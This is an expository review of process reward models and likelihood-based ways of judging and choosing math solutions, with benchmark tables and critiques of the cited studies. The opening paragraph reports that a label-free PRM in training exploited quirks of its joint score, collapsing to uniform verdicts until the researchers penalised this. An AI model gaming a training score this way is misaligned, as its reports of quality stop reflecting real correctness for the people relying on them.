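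This approach can fail because the most consistent way to mark a batch is to mark every solution the same. The joint score became too high when every solution was marked as wrong at the first step, or when all were marked as error-free, because the model continued the pattern. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these two categories. They also reward uPRM for keeping some uncertainty. When this reward was weak, the predictions became almost certain by the 400th of 1,000 training updates and reached the highest joint scores. The researchers suspected that the PRM was exploiting quirks of the score, so they rejected this setting and did not fully maximise the model's likelihood.

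uPRM itself is the same Qwen model with small trainable additions to its layers and a new output that gives each step a probability of being correct. In training it proposes error positions for solutions from PRM800K, with the human labels removed, and reinforcement learning favours proposals with a high joint score. This took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors. The finished uPRM reads one solution at a time, like any other PRM.

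It scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench, for a mean of 48.4. The next table gives the percentage of errors each judge located and the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

| Use of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability, untrained | 37 / 75 | 33 / 61 | 22 / 46 | 19 / 44 |
| uPRM | 44 / 89 | 41 / 72 | 35 / 55 | 34 / 48 |
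| One written critique, untrained | 48 / 94 | 40 / 87 | 31 / 76 | 27 / 73 |

uPRM beats the untrained verdicts by 11 points of F1 on average, but is still slightly worse than one written critique from the model it started as. On the two hardest sets it locates more errors than the critiques do. It also rejects about half of the correct solutions there. Its practical advantage over writing is speed, because it scores a solution in one pass.

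Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the improvement to joint scoring, since the baseline uses the same model and prompt. But the comparison isn't fully controlled, because uPRM also went through 1,000 training updates and the baseline didn't. A model trained the same way on separate scores for each solution would show whether joint scoring caused the improvement, but they don't report one. They also don't give a ProcessBench score for sPRM, which has the same architecture as uPRM but was trained on PRM800K's human labels. The closest available figure is 56.5, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on the same labels and has half as many parameters.

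There may also be better ways to train without labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) starts from the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but labels each step by a vote over repeated verifications. The resulting PRM scored 67.5, slightly more than the 66.4 of a version whose verifier could see the reference answers. The voted labels matched the researchers' own labels on 89 percent of 788 steps, compared with 76 percent for labels from a single verification. The experiments may differ in other ways, such as the verifying model, but the 19-point gap between their scores suggests that the marks' probabilities are not the best training signal.

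### Why best-of-8 hardly separates the PRMs

Gadetsky and colleagues accept that uPRM may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors, but argue that it can still be useful for choosing answers, guiding a search or training a model. They tested how well it chooses answers with a best-of-8 test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem and the PRM picked one. Averaged over MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, uPRM picked a correct solution 60.1 percent of the time. Nine supervised PRMs scored between 60.0 and 60.8, and a perfect judge would have scored 69.1.

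All the PRMs perform about equally well on this test, so it doesn't show that uPRM is as good as a supervised PRM in general. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B got 60.0 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B got 60.6, though they score 26.6 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. Skywork-PRM-7B, which scores 42.1 on ProcessBench, got the best result. Repeated runs of uPRM varied by 2.2 points (one standard deviation) on Minerva Math alone. That adds roughly 0.8 points of variation to the three-set average, enough to cover the entire range of the supervised models.

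Part of the reason is that best-of-8 checks only final answers, so two solutions with the same right answer count equally even if one contains a wrong step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found that this can reverse the ranking of PRMs. Training on labels from sampled continuations gave better best-of-8 results than training on human labels, but worse results on ProcessBench.

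How step scores are combined probably matters too. Gadetsky and colleagues rank each solution by the score of its last step. The Qwen team multiplied the scores of all the steps, and the PRMs' results were much more spread out, even though the solution writer was the same and the three problem sets were nearly the same. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 59.4 on those sets, while five other PRMs that appear in both papers averaged between 54.6 and 56.4. The Qwen team also found that using only the last step helps PRMs trained on sampled continuations and hurts those trained on human or language-model labels. Ranking by the last step would therefore tend to bring the results of weak and strong PRMs closer together.

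Majority voting averaged 57.6 in the Qwen team's test, better than all of those PRMs except Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The best-of-8 comparison with uPRM has no majority-voting result, so it doesn't show that any of its ten PRMs is worth using. It also omits the untrained verdict probability. PRMs with lower ProcessBench scores than the untrained judge reached 60.0 on this test, so the judge might well have reached it too. If so, the training would have brought no improvement on this test.

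### Judging a step by surprise

Another way to look for errors is to use a step's token probabilities, without asking the model for a verdict. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) gives the usual intuition that reliable text should be probable under the model, while unreliable text often isn't. It scores a step by its least probable token. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) includes a judge of this kind among its baselines for detecting factual errors. That judge compares a step's average log-probability with a cut-off chosen on labelled validation data.

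The intuition works only if the model assigns mistakes a low likelihood, and whether it does seems to depend on who made them. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students and had language models write 224 answers to the same 14 problems while imitating students. Experts marked both sets. The researchers then used Qwen3-8B to measure the likelihood of the passages that contained errors. The mean was 0.11 for the students' errors and 0.33 for the models' errors.

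These figures come from the probe model's next-token prediction at the end of each step. The following step's score is the highest probability that prediction gives to any token in the step, not the probability of the whole step. If the following step is "so x = 12" and the prediction gives "so" 0.05, "x" 0.20 and the step's other tokens less, the score is 0.20, even though "x" isn't the next token. A passage with several steps is scored by its highest-scoring step. Longer steps and passages therefore tend to score higher, which could explain some of the difference. But perplexity showed a difference in the same direction, as did probe models from two other families, so the models' errors probably are more predictable.

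That is a problem for finding errors by how unlikely a step is, because in most applications, as on ProcessBench, a reward model scores text that a language model wrote. A likelihood cut-off low enough to avoid flagging ordinary steps might miss a model's fluent mistake, even if it catches a student's strange leap in reasoning.

The comparison covers only errors. Testing whether low likelihood reveals mistakes would also require the likelihoods of correct steps by the same writers. If the students' correct steps also average about 0.11, a low likelihood identifies human writing but doesn't measure correctness. A likelihood-based judge would then give human writing low scores whether or not it was correct. This may be what happened to perplexity on RewardMATH, where the correct solutions were rewrites of human ones.

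Mao and colleagues tried to rule out style as the cause by rewriting the students' steps in a standard format. The mean likelihood fell from 0.11 to 0.06 instead of rising towards the models' level. They take this to mean that the difference comes from the reasoning, not its presentation. But the rewriting nearly halved the score even though it was supposed to leave the reasoning unchanged, so the measure clearly responds to wording.

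Models that judge in writing also struggle with unfamiliar reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's marks matched the experts' exactly on 67.6 percent of the model-written answers but only 37.7 percent of the students' answers. A second human marker agreed with the first on 82 percent of a sample of the students' answers.

*PRMBench* (2025) would be a useful further test, since it measures the simplicity and soundness of steps and a judge's sensitivity to subtle flaws. The simplicity part would be particularly hard for a judge that flags surprising steps, because it penalises redundant steps, and a step that repeats earlier work is usually easy to predict. The published PRMBench results cover trained PRMs and models that write their verdicts. GPRM scores 74.6, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 65.5 and GPT-4o 66.8 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which includes no untrained likelihood judge. *Efficient Process Reward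 Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) comes closer to such a judge by replacing sampled continuations with an information-based reward, but it uses that reward to train a PRM.

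## Choosing among samples and steering a search

In the three benchmarks, a judge assesses finished solutions. In practice, a model writes several solutions to one problem, and the judge helps decide which answer to return. The judge can choose among completed solutions or intervene while the model is still writing. Chegini and Feizi tried both with the same likelihoods, and intervening during writing worked far better.

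### Scoring a solution in short chunks

In this method, a small model proposes k chunks of L tokens each to continue the solution so far. A large model computes the chunks' probabilities but generates no text. The method adds the highest-scoring chunk to the solution and repeats these steps until an added chunk ends the solution.

There are two selection rules. Likelihood-Guided Selection (LGS) uses the large model's length-normalised log-probability. Contrastive-Guided Selection (CGS) uses the contrastive score, which subtracts the small model's log-probability from the large model's.

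Chegini and Feizi compare both rules with a search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest PRM on ProcessBench in the earlier table. That search works the same way, except that the candidates are whole reasoning steps and the PRM scores them. For the two smaller writers, they chose L so that the large model intervened about as often as the PRM. On MATH with the Qwen models, for example, the large model made 11.6 choices per solution and the PRM made 16.6. The 7B writer used 20-token chunks throughout.

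The five test sets are GSM8K (1,319 problems), MATH (500), Minerva Math (272), AMC23 (40) and AIME24 (30). Results on AMC23 and AIME24 are averages of three runs. "Alone" means the model uses greedy decoding, always writing its most probable next token.

| Writer and large model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 32B, k = 32 | Small model alone | 55.6 | 52.8 | 19.1 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
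| | LGS | 90.4 | 68.2 | 36.0 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| | CGS | 92.5 | 69.6 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 11.1 |
| | PRM-guided search | 92.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| | Large model alone | 94.8 | 78.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama 1B and 70B, k = 32 | Small model alone | 41.9 | 25.2 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| | LGS | 81.2 | 41.8 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 4.4 |
| | CGS | 83.9 | 46.2 | 21.7 | 29.2 | 10.0 |
| | PRM-guided search | 77.3 | 46.8 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 5.6 |
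| | Large model alone | 95.1 | 68.0 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, k = 16 | Small model alone | 82.6 | 70.0 | 51.8 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| | LGS | 92.1 | 80.2 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| | CGS | 91.7 | 81.8 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 15.6 |
| | PRM-guided search | 95.5 | 84.0 | 63.6 | 65.0 | 17.8 |
| | Large model alone | 90.5 | 80.6 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 20.0 |

With the 1.5B writer, CGS and the PRM tie on GSM8K and MATH. CGS leads by 6.6 points (18 problems) on Minerva Math and by slightly more at k = 8 and k = 16, so the lead is probably real. CGS achieves this with a 32B judge that has less than half the PRM's parameters. The leads are mostly larger with the Llama models, but the PRM is a Qwen model and may be less accurate on steps that a Llama model wrote.

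The comparison with the 7B writer is the fairest of the three, because the judge and the PRM both have 72 billion parameters and come from the same family. The PRM averaged 65.2 over the five sets, narrowly ahead of CGS at 63.7. Its largest lead was on GSM8K, where it got about 50 more problems right. CGS did no better on that set than majority voting over 16 samples, which scored 91.9 without a large model.

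### Why the same likelihoods fail on finished solutions

Chegini and Feizi also had the small model finish k solutions and chose the one with the highest length-normalised log-probability under the large model. On MATH, with a 1.5B model generating the solutions, the accuracy of this best-of-N method fell from 55.8 percent at k = 8 to 52.6 percent at k = 32, while majority voting over the same number of samples rose from 56.6 to 63.0 percent.

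They attribute the failure to timing, because a judge of finished solutions cannot repair an early mistake. But timing can't be the main reason on MATH, where the likelihoods failed to pick out correct solutions that were available. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 83.8 percent of the problems, so a perfect judge of finished solutions would have scored 83.8, well above the 69.6 that CGS reached by intervening.

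One likely reason is that a single mistake hardly changes the average over a whole solution, as on RewardMATH. The same mistake lowers the average 20 times as much in a 20-token chunk as in a 400-token solution. Competing chunks also continue the same text, so their scores differ only because of the next few words, while finished solutions can differ in wording, layout and length from the first line onwards, which also affects their scores.

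Dilution explains why a judge is weak, but not why it gets worse with more samples. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers an explanation. Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring solution, so the result depends on whether correct or incorrect solutions are more common among the very highest scores, regardless of which group scores higher on average. Suppose half the solutions are correct and both groups' scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct solutions, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. Correct solutions score higher on average, but incorrect ones are about twice as common among scores above 2 and about seven times as common above 3. The more solutions the model writes, the more likely the highest score is to fall in that range.

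Kang and colleagues found a similar decline when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored its own solutions. When they chose solutions by perplexity, accuracy on MATH fell from 53.3 percent with 8 samples to 52.0 percent with 64. They also found that perplexity gives good scores to responses that never reach an answer, often because the model has started repeating itself. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so it may account for some of the high-scoring failures.

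Whole-solution likelihoods can still help a little. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) drew 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.25, which strongly favors the likeliest tokens. Keeping the solution with the highest mean log-probability solved 77.0 percent of the problems, compared with 75.4 percent for a single sample. Du and colleagues' perplexity test used the same model, problem set and number of samples at a temperature of 1.0, and scored 55.8 percent. The higher temperature produces more bad samples, but choosing the most probable of 16 should avoid most of them, so the 21-point gap strengthens the suspicion that Du and colleagues chose the solutions with the highest perplexity instead of the lowest.

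### The bias towards longer steps

The chunks have a fixed length to avoid a bias toward longer steps. Chegini and Feizi split the small model's solutions into natural reasoning steps and had the 32B model score the first two. Longer steps had a higher mean probability, even though the mean already divides by length.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found the same pattern in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense in which models choose how a passage continues. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72 percent of the time when the correct ending was the longest option and 59 percent when it wasn't. They point out that the opening tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, and that later tokens get easier as the context grows. If the first five tokens of any reasoning step have an average log-probability of −2.0 and the rest −0.3, a 10-token step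 averages −1.15 and a 40-token step −0.51, even when neither contains better reasoning.

Summing instead of averaging reverses the bias. When Talwar and colleagues chose among samples from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, selecting by the sum scored 62.6 percent on MATH500 and selecting by the mean scored 67.2 percent. When the candidates are chunks of equal length, the sum and the mean rank them identically, so neither bias affects the choice. A chunk that ends the solution early can be shorter than the others, so the biases can still affect its rank.

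Chegini and Feizi's evidence for the bias has a weakness because it compares steps from different problems, and the longer steps may simply contain more routine algebra. Their test of chunk length is more direct. Accuracy was stable at 10 and 20 tokens, usually lower at 100, and much lower when one chunk covered the whole solution.

### How much of the gain is the large model's skill?

In RewardMATH and ProcessBench, a model scored other models' work, and its own ability roughly limited how well it could judge. Here the judge is also far better than the writer at solving the problems. With the two smaller writers, neither rule ever beats the large model working alone. On MATH, CGS closes about two thirds of the gap between the small and large Qwen models and about half of the gap between the two Llama models.

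The shorter the chunks, the more the large model shapes the text. If chunks were one token long and the small model proposed every plausible token, LGS would produce the large model's own greedy solution. The large model only chooses among finished texts when a single chunk covers the whole solution. Short chunks give the best results, as one would expect if the method works by transferring the large model's skill. CGS needs a second model because subtracting a model's log-probability from itself always gives zero.

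A proper test would have the small model score its own chunks. Chegini and Feizi report no such run, but Talwar and colleagues tested something close to it. Their method generates sixteen solutions in parallel. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest log-probability under the model generating them and copies each one to bring the group back to sixteen. Compared with ordinary sampling at the same low temperature, this raised MATH500 accuracy from 63.1 to 70.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 75.4 to 76.9 for the Instruct version, and from 41.7 to 45.6 for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered accuracy for all three models, by 1.7 to 2.9 points.

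A model can improve its own mathematics somewhat by following its own likelihoods. LGS with a 72B judge raised a 7B writer's MATH score by 10.2 points. A large part of that chunk-level gain probably comes from the stronger model, though the settings differ too much to say exactly how much. This doesn't affect the comparison with the 72B PRM, which also brings in a larger model's knowledge, but it weakens the case for using the method when the large model could solve the problem itself. With k = 8 on MATH, the large Qwen model has to read about 3,900 candidate tokens per problem, while its own solution takes 385. Reading is much faster per token than writing, but the large model's own solution is right more often.

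### Self-certainty against voting and trained reward models

Kang and colleagues designed self-certainty, which measures how peaked a model's predictions are, for a model that scores its own samples. They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on CRUXEval-O, where the task is to predict a Python program's output. The table gives accuracy with 64 samples per problem, except for greedy decoding, which uses one.

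| Method | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 84.0 | 48.0 | 39.9 |
| Perplexity | 87.8 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Self-certainty | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority voting | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Majority voting weighted by self-certainty rank | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 |
| Outcome reward model, 3B | 89.9 | – | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.2 | – | 48.6 |

Self-certainty beats perplexity on all three sets, and unlike perplexity it improves on MATH as the number of samples grows. It performs roughly as well as the small outcome reward model on GSM8K and much better on CRUXEval-O. The process reward model beats self-certainty on both GSM8K and CRUXEval-O, even though predicting program output is very different from the mathematics it was trained on. Majority voting beats self-certainty on every set, just as it beat answer confidence on MATH500.

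Kang and colleagues therefore combine self-certainty with majority voting. They rank the N responses by self-certainty, and the response with rank r casts (N − r + 1)^p votes for its answer. In one example, six responses to a word problem give the answers 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50, ordered from highest to lowest self-certainty. The correct answer is 64. Self-certainty alone picks 12.5 and majority voting picks 50, but the combined method with p = 1 picks 64, which gets 9 votes while the other two answers get 6 each. The average benefit is 0.7 points on MATH and zero on GSM8K. The best p varies with the number of samples, so Kang and colleagues recommend tuning it on labelled problems.

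Self-certainty did worse as a baseline in Chegini and Feizi's experiments. When the small model scored its own solutions, self-certainty did worse than majority voting in 24 of 30 settings. On MATH, the 1.5B model scored 52.6 percent at both k = 8 and k = 32, no better than with a single greedy solution. Using the 32B model's self-certainty raised this only to 53.6 percent, so a stronger judge isn't enough when it scores only finished solutions.

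Self-certainty is most useful for tasks where no two responses match, so voting is impossible. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using it to choose among 64 programs raised accuracy from 19.1 to 21.9 percent for the Llama model and from 52.1 to 55.4 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

### Sampling from sharpened likelihoods

Instead of scoring samples afterwards, a sampler can be built to produce high-likelihood solutions in the first place. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw responses from the power distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to

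$$p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

They use α = 4, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Reinforcement learning on a model's own log-probabilities produces the same kind of sharpened distribution, but this method involves no training.

Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model's choices, but one token at a time. Suppose the first token can be A or B. A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, while B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. A temperature of 1/4 raises the first-token probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, to the fourth power, which gives B an 84 percent chance. The power distribution instead raises the probabilities of whole solutions to the fourth power, which gives A an 84 percent chance.

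Sampling from it exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. The algorithm accepts the rewrite with a probability that depends mainly on how likely the new version is compared with the old. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. On MATH500, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

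| MATH500 accuracy | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

The last column shows results for models trained on MATH problems with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the two Qwen models, power sampling comes close to GRPO and beats it by 4 to 6 points on the programming test HumanEval. For Phi, power sampling scores 73.2 percent on HumanEval and GRPO scores 13.4, a gap of 60 points. GRPO training lowered Phi's score from 21.3 percent, but that drop explains only about 8 points of the gap. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra compute, accounts for most of the gain on MATH500 in all three models.

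Later work made the sampler faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many candidate solutions in parallel and periodically replaces unpromising ones with copies of better ones. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and ran 7 to 40 times faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that power sampling beats best-of-N, with scores of 70.6 and 65.0 in one comparison. Its figures for the original sampler on two models exactly match Karan and Du's, so they were probably copied and don't count as a replication.

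*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an independent replication, found much smaller gains from power sampling. Compared with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 for three base models, which still scored about 10 points lower than the same models after reinforcement learning. It brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME competition problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12 to 22 percent and roughly doubled the share that ended in repetition.

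Talwar and colleagues doubt that the power distribution is the source of the gains. They show that the samplers stay far from it at realistic budgets and act like a search for high-likelihood text. Their simple method of keeping four of sixteen solutions every 64 tokens came within about a point of Power-SMC on MATH500. They also fine-tuned models to follow the power distribution more closely. This had the best results of any method for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 78.4 on MATH500 and 41.0 on GPQA, but did worse than Power-SMC for Phi on MATH500. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses when fine-tuned this way, as expected from the bias in summed log-probabilities.

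Sharpening can also make majority voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, took votes over power samples instead of ordinary ones, and accuracy fell in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. In the example with A and B, if B's three solutions all reach the right answer and A's reaches a wrong one, the right answer starts with 60 percent of the probability and would win a vote over many samples. Sharpening reduces its share to 16 percent. The vote can get worse even when the total probability of correct solutions rises, if one wrong answer gains more.

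### Discarding low-confidence solutions before a vote

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the vote and use the model's probabilities to decide which solutions to include. Their confidence measure resembles self-certainty but uses only the most likely tokens at each position. They average it over part of a solution, such as the last 2,048 tokens, because an average over the whole solution can hide a local breakdown. Then they discard the least confident solutions and weight the remaining votes by confidence.

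With 512 solutions per problem, keeping only the 10 percent with the most confident endings beat majority voting in 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and raised the average score from 83.7 to 86.0. DeepSeek-8B gained the most, from 69.6 to 83.9 on the HMMT 2025 competition, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9 to 88.9 on the same problems. Weighting votes by average confidence without discarding any solutions changed the results by less than half a point. Stopping a solution early when its confidence dropped cut generated tokens by up to 85 percent.

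Confidence scores may partly reflect length. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested the version that scores a solution by its least confident 2,048-token stretch. Longer solutions have more chances to contain a low-confidence stretch, and they are also wrong more often. Given one correct and one incorrect solution to the same MATH500 problem, this score ranked the correct one higher 59 percent of the time. Choosing the shorter solution picked the correct one 72 percent of the time. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than chance on either MATH500 or GSM8K.

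That audit used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and many of its solutions were shorter than a single window, so it doesn't refute the gains that Fu and colleagues found with larger models on harder problems. But preferring short solutions takes almost no computation, so it is a baseline that a confidence filter should beat.

### Ranking an agent's actions

A language model that controls a robot or a web browser could also use its likelihoods to rank possible actions. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, is an early example. Its language model scored each available skill by how probable the skill's description was as the next step of a plan. Because a sensible action can still be impossible, SayCan multiplied this score by a trained estimate of whether the robot could carry out the skill in its current situation. Likelihoods alone therefore don't explain its success.

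Kang and colleagues suggest that self-certainty could replace token probabilities in soft self-consistency, a 2024 method for language-model agents, but they report no results for it. There is very little evidence on scoring actions. The experiments with chunk guidance, power sampling and confidence filtering all scored written answers, so they don't test whether likelihoods would match a trained judge of actions. Descriptions of actions also differ in length and in how common their wording is, which would bring back the biases that fixed-length chunks avoid.

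## The same model read through its probabilities and through a trained readout

In most comparisons so far, the likelihood judge and the trained reward model are different networks, so either may score higher because of its size or training data. A few studies control for this by using the same language model and changing only how they get a score from it. The usual alternative to token probabilities is a readout of the hidden states, the lists of several thousand numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. The network calculates its logits from the last layer's hidden states, so the logits can't contain more information about correctness than the hidden states do. But finding that information usually takes labelled examples.

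### One model, one dataset, two rewards

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model from the same starting model, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit reward model is the ordinary kind, with a linear layer on the final hidden state. The implicit reward model uses log-probabilities, like the DPO models on RM-Bench:

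$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant.

The experiment used six post-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on either 2,000 pairs of chat responses or 1,000 pairs of solutions from RewardMATH. Both kinds of reward model ranked over 99 percent of their training pairs correctly, so any difference on new pairs comes from how they generalise. The table gives their average accuracy. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

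| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| | The same pairs in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| | The same pairs in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
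| | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The explicit version scores about ten points higher on new chat pairs. After training on RewardMATH, it also scores almost perfectly on RewardBench's mathematics, where the implicit version is at chance. But the implicit version does better on code after training on either chat or RewardMATH, and on RewardBench's mathematics after chat training.

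A model could score 97 on RewardMATH by memorising correct solutions, because the benchmark has only 483 of them and the 1,200 pairs used for training and testing must repeat many. The implicit version's 22-point lead on RewardBench's mathematics after chat training may come from the difference in style between that benchmark's correct and wrong solutions. The two versions tie on RewardMATH, which reduces that difference.

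### Explanations that don't work

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts a common explanation for the weakness of implicit models, which is that they have to learn to write good responses while explicit models only have to recognise them. An implicit model's reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how large it is. To put correct responses ahead by a margin δ, the model never needs to make them more than exp(δ/β) times as probable as before. If that factor is 1,000 and the starting model wrote a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still write one only once in a billion.

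Another test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. An implicit reward model with 1 billion parameters distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit version. When the implicit model was used to generate routes, it produced no valid ones.

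The researchers tested two other explanations for the gap. The first was that the implicit reward adds up probabilities along the whole response, while the explicit reward uses only the final hidden state, so they trained an explicit model on the average of all the response's hidden states. The second was the implicit reward's reference term, so they trained an implicit model without it. The gap remained in both cases.

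### Learning words instead of meanings

The explanation that Razin and colleagues support is that implicit reward models learn too much about particular words. Suppose that training changes only the final layer, and leaves the hidden states h as they are. One training step on a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ then changes the explicit reward of some new response in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\,h_{y^+}-h_{y^-}\rangle$$

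Only the hidden states matter here. If "yes" and "absolutely" lead to similar hidden states, a step that rewards one will also reward the other.

The change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, with one token a from the new response and one token b from the training response. Each pair has a coefficient, which for tokens of the chosen response is

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-p(a\mid c_b)-p(b\mid c_a)+\sum_v p(v\mid c_a)\,p(v\mid c_b)$$

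where c_a and c_b are the contexts in which the two tokens appear. Say that in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "absolutely" 0.4 and "nope" 0.1. For a training step that favours "yes", the coefficient is 0.42 for "yes" itself, −0.48 for "absolutely" and −0.18 for "nope". Learning to prefer "yes" therefore pushes down its synonym more than its opposite, because the synonym was the more likely replacement.

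A small experiment shows the same effect. The training prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the chosen responses were four fixed ways of agreeing, such as "A truthful reply is yes". Both versions learned these perfectly. When the test used new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely", the explicit version was still right every time, but the implicit version was right about 2 percent of the time.

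The evidence from ordinary chat responses is weaker. Paraphrasing lowered both versions' accuracy by between six and seven points, and translation hurt the explicit version more. The implicit version was already less accurate on the original wording. Razin and colleagues reply that new chat pairs already differ in wording from the training pairs. This is reasonable, but it means the paraphrase test adds little to their case.

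They also trained a third version, whose reward is the verdict probability. It scored 71.4 on new chat pairs and averaged 66.6 on the three reworded sets, close to the explicit version. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 91.8 on RewardBench's mathematics, compared with 51.5 for the implicit version. The implicit version's weakness therefore comes from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, not from reading a reward from a token's probability as such.

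### What this implies for an untrained likelihood

Every reward model in this experiment was trained on preferences, so the results don't show how well an untrained model's likelihoods rank responses. Before training, the implicit reward is zero for every response, because π_θ and π_ref are the same model. The explanation is about how training on one response affects others, so it can't account for the mistakes of a model without such training.

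This experiment doesn't measure how sensitive an untrained likelihood is to wording, though it is sensitive in its own way. The results are more useful to someone who has labels and must choose how to use them. For new responses of a familiar kind, an explicit reward model or a trained verdict is the safer choice. This is better evidence than the poor result of the classifier that Du and colleagues trained on their answer-confidence data, because here neither version was used to choose the training pairs.

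### A likelihood ratio as a step reward

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, provide the missing comparison between a trained and an untrained likelihood. Their main aim was to get a PRM without step labels. They train an implicit reward model on whole solutions, using only whether the final answer is right, and then score each step by the same log-ratio over that step's tokens:

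$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{step } t\mid x,\text{earlier steps})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{step } t\mid x,\text{earlier steps})}$$

The justification is an identity. Let q_t be the sum of these rewards up to step t, and r(y) the reward of the complete solution. Then

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid\text{steps } 1,\dots,t\big]$$

q_t is therefore a kind of average of the final rewards the solution could still get if the reference model finished it. For example, suppose the trained model assigns the steps so far twice the probability that the reference model does, and the solution has two possible endings. The reference model gives each ending a probability of 0.5, while the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios for the complete solutions are 2 × 0.8/0.5 = 3.2 and 2 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.8, and their average is 2, which is the ratio for the steps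 so far.

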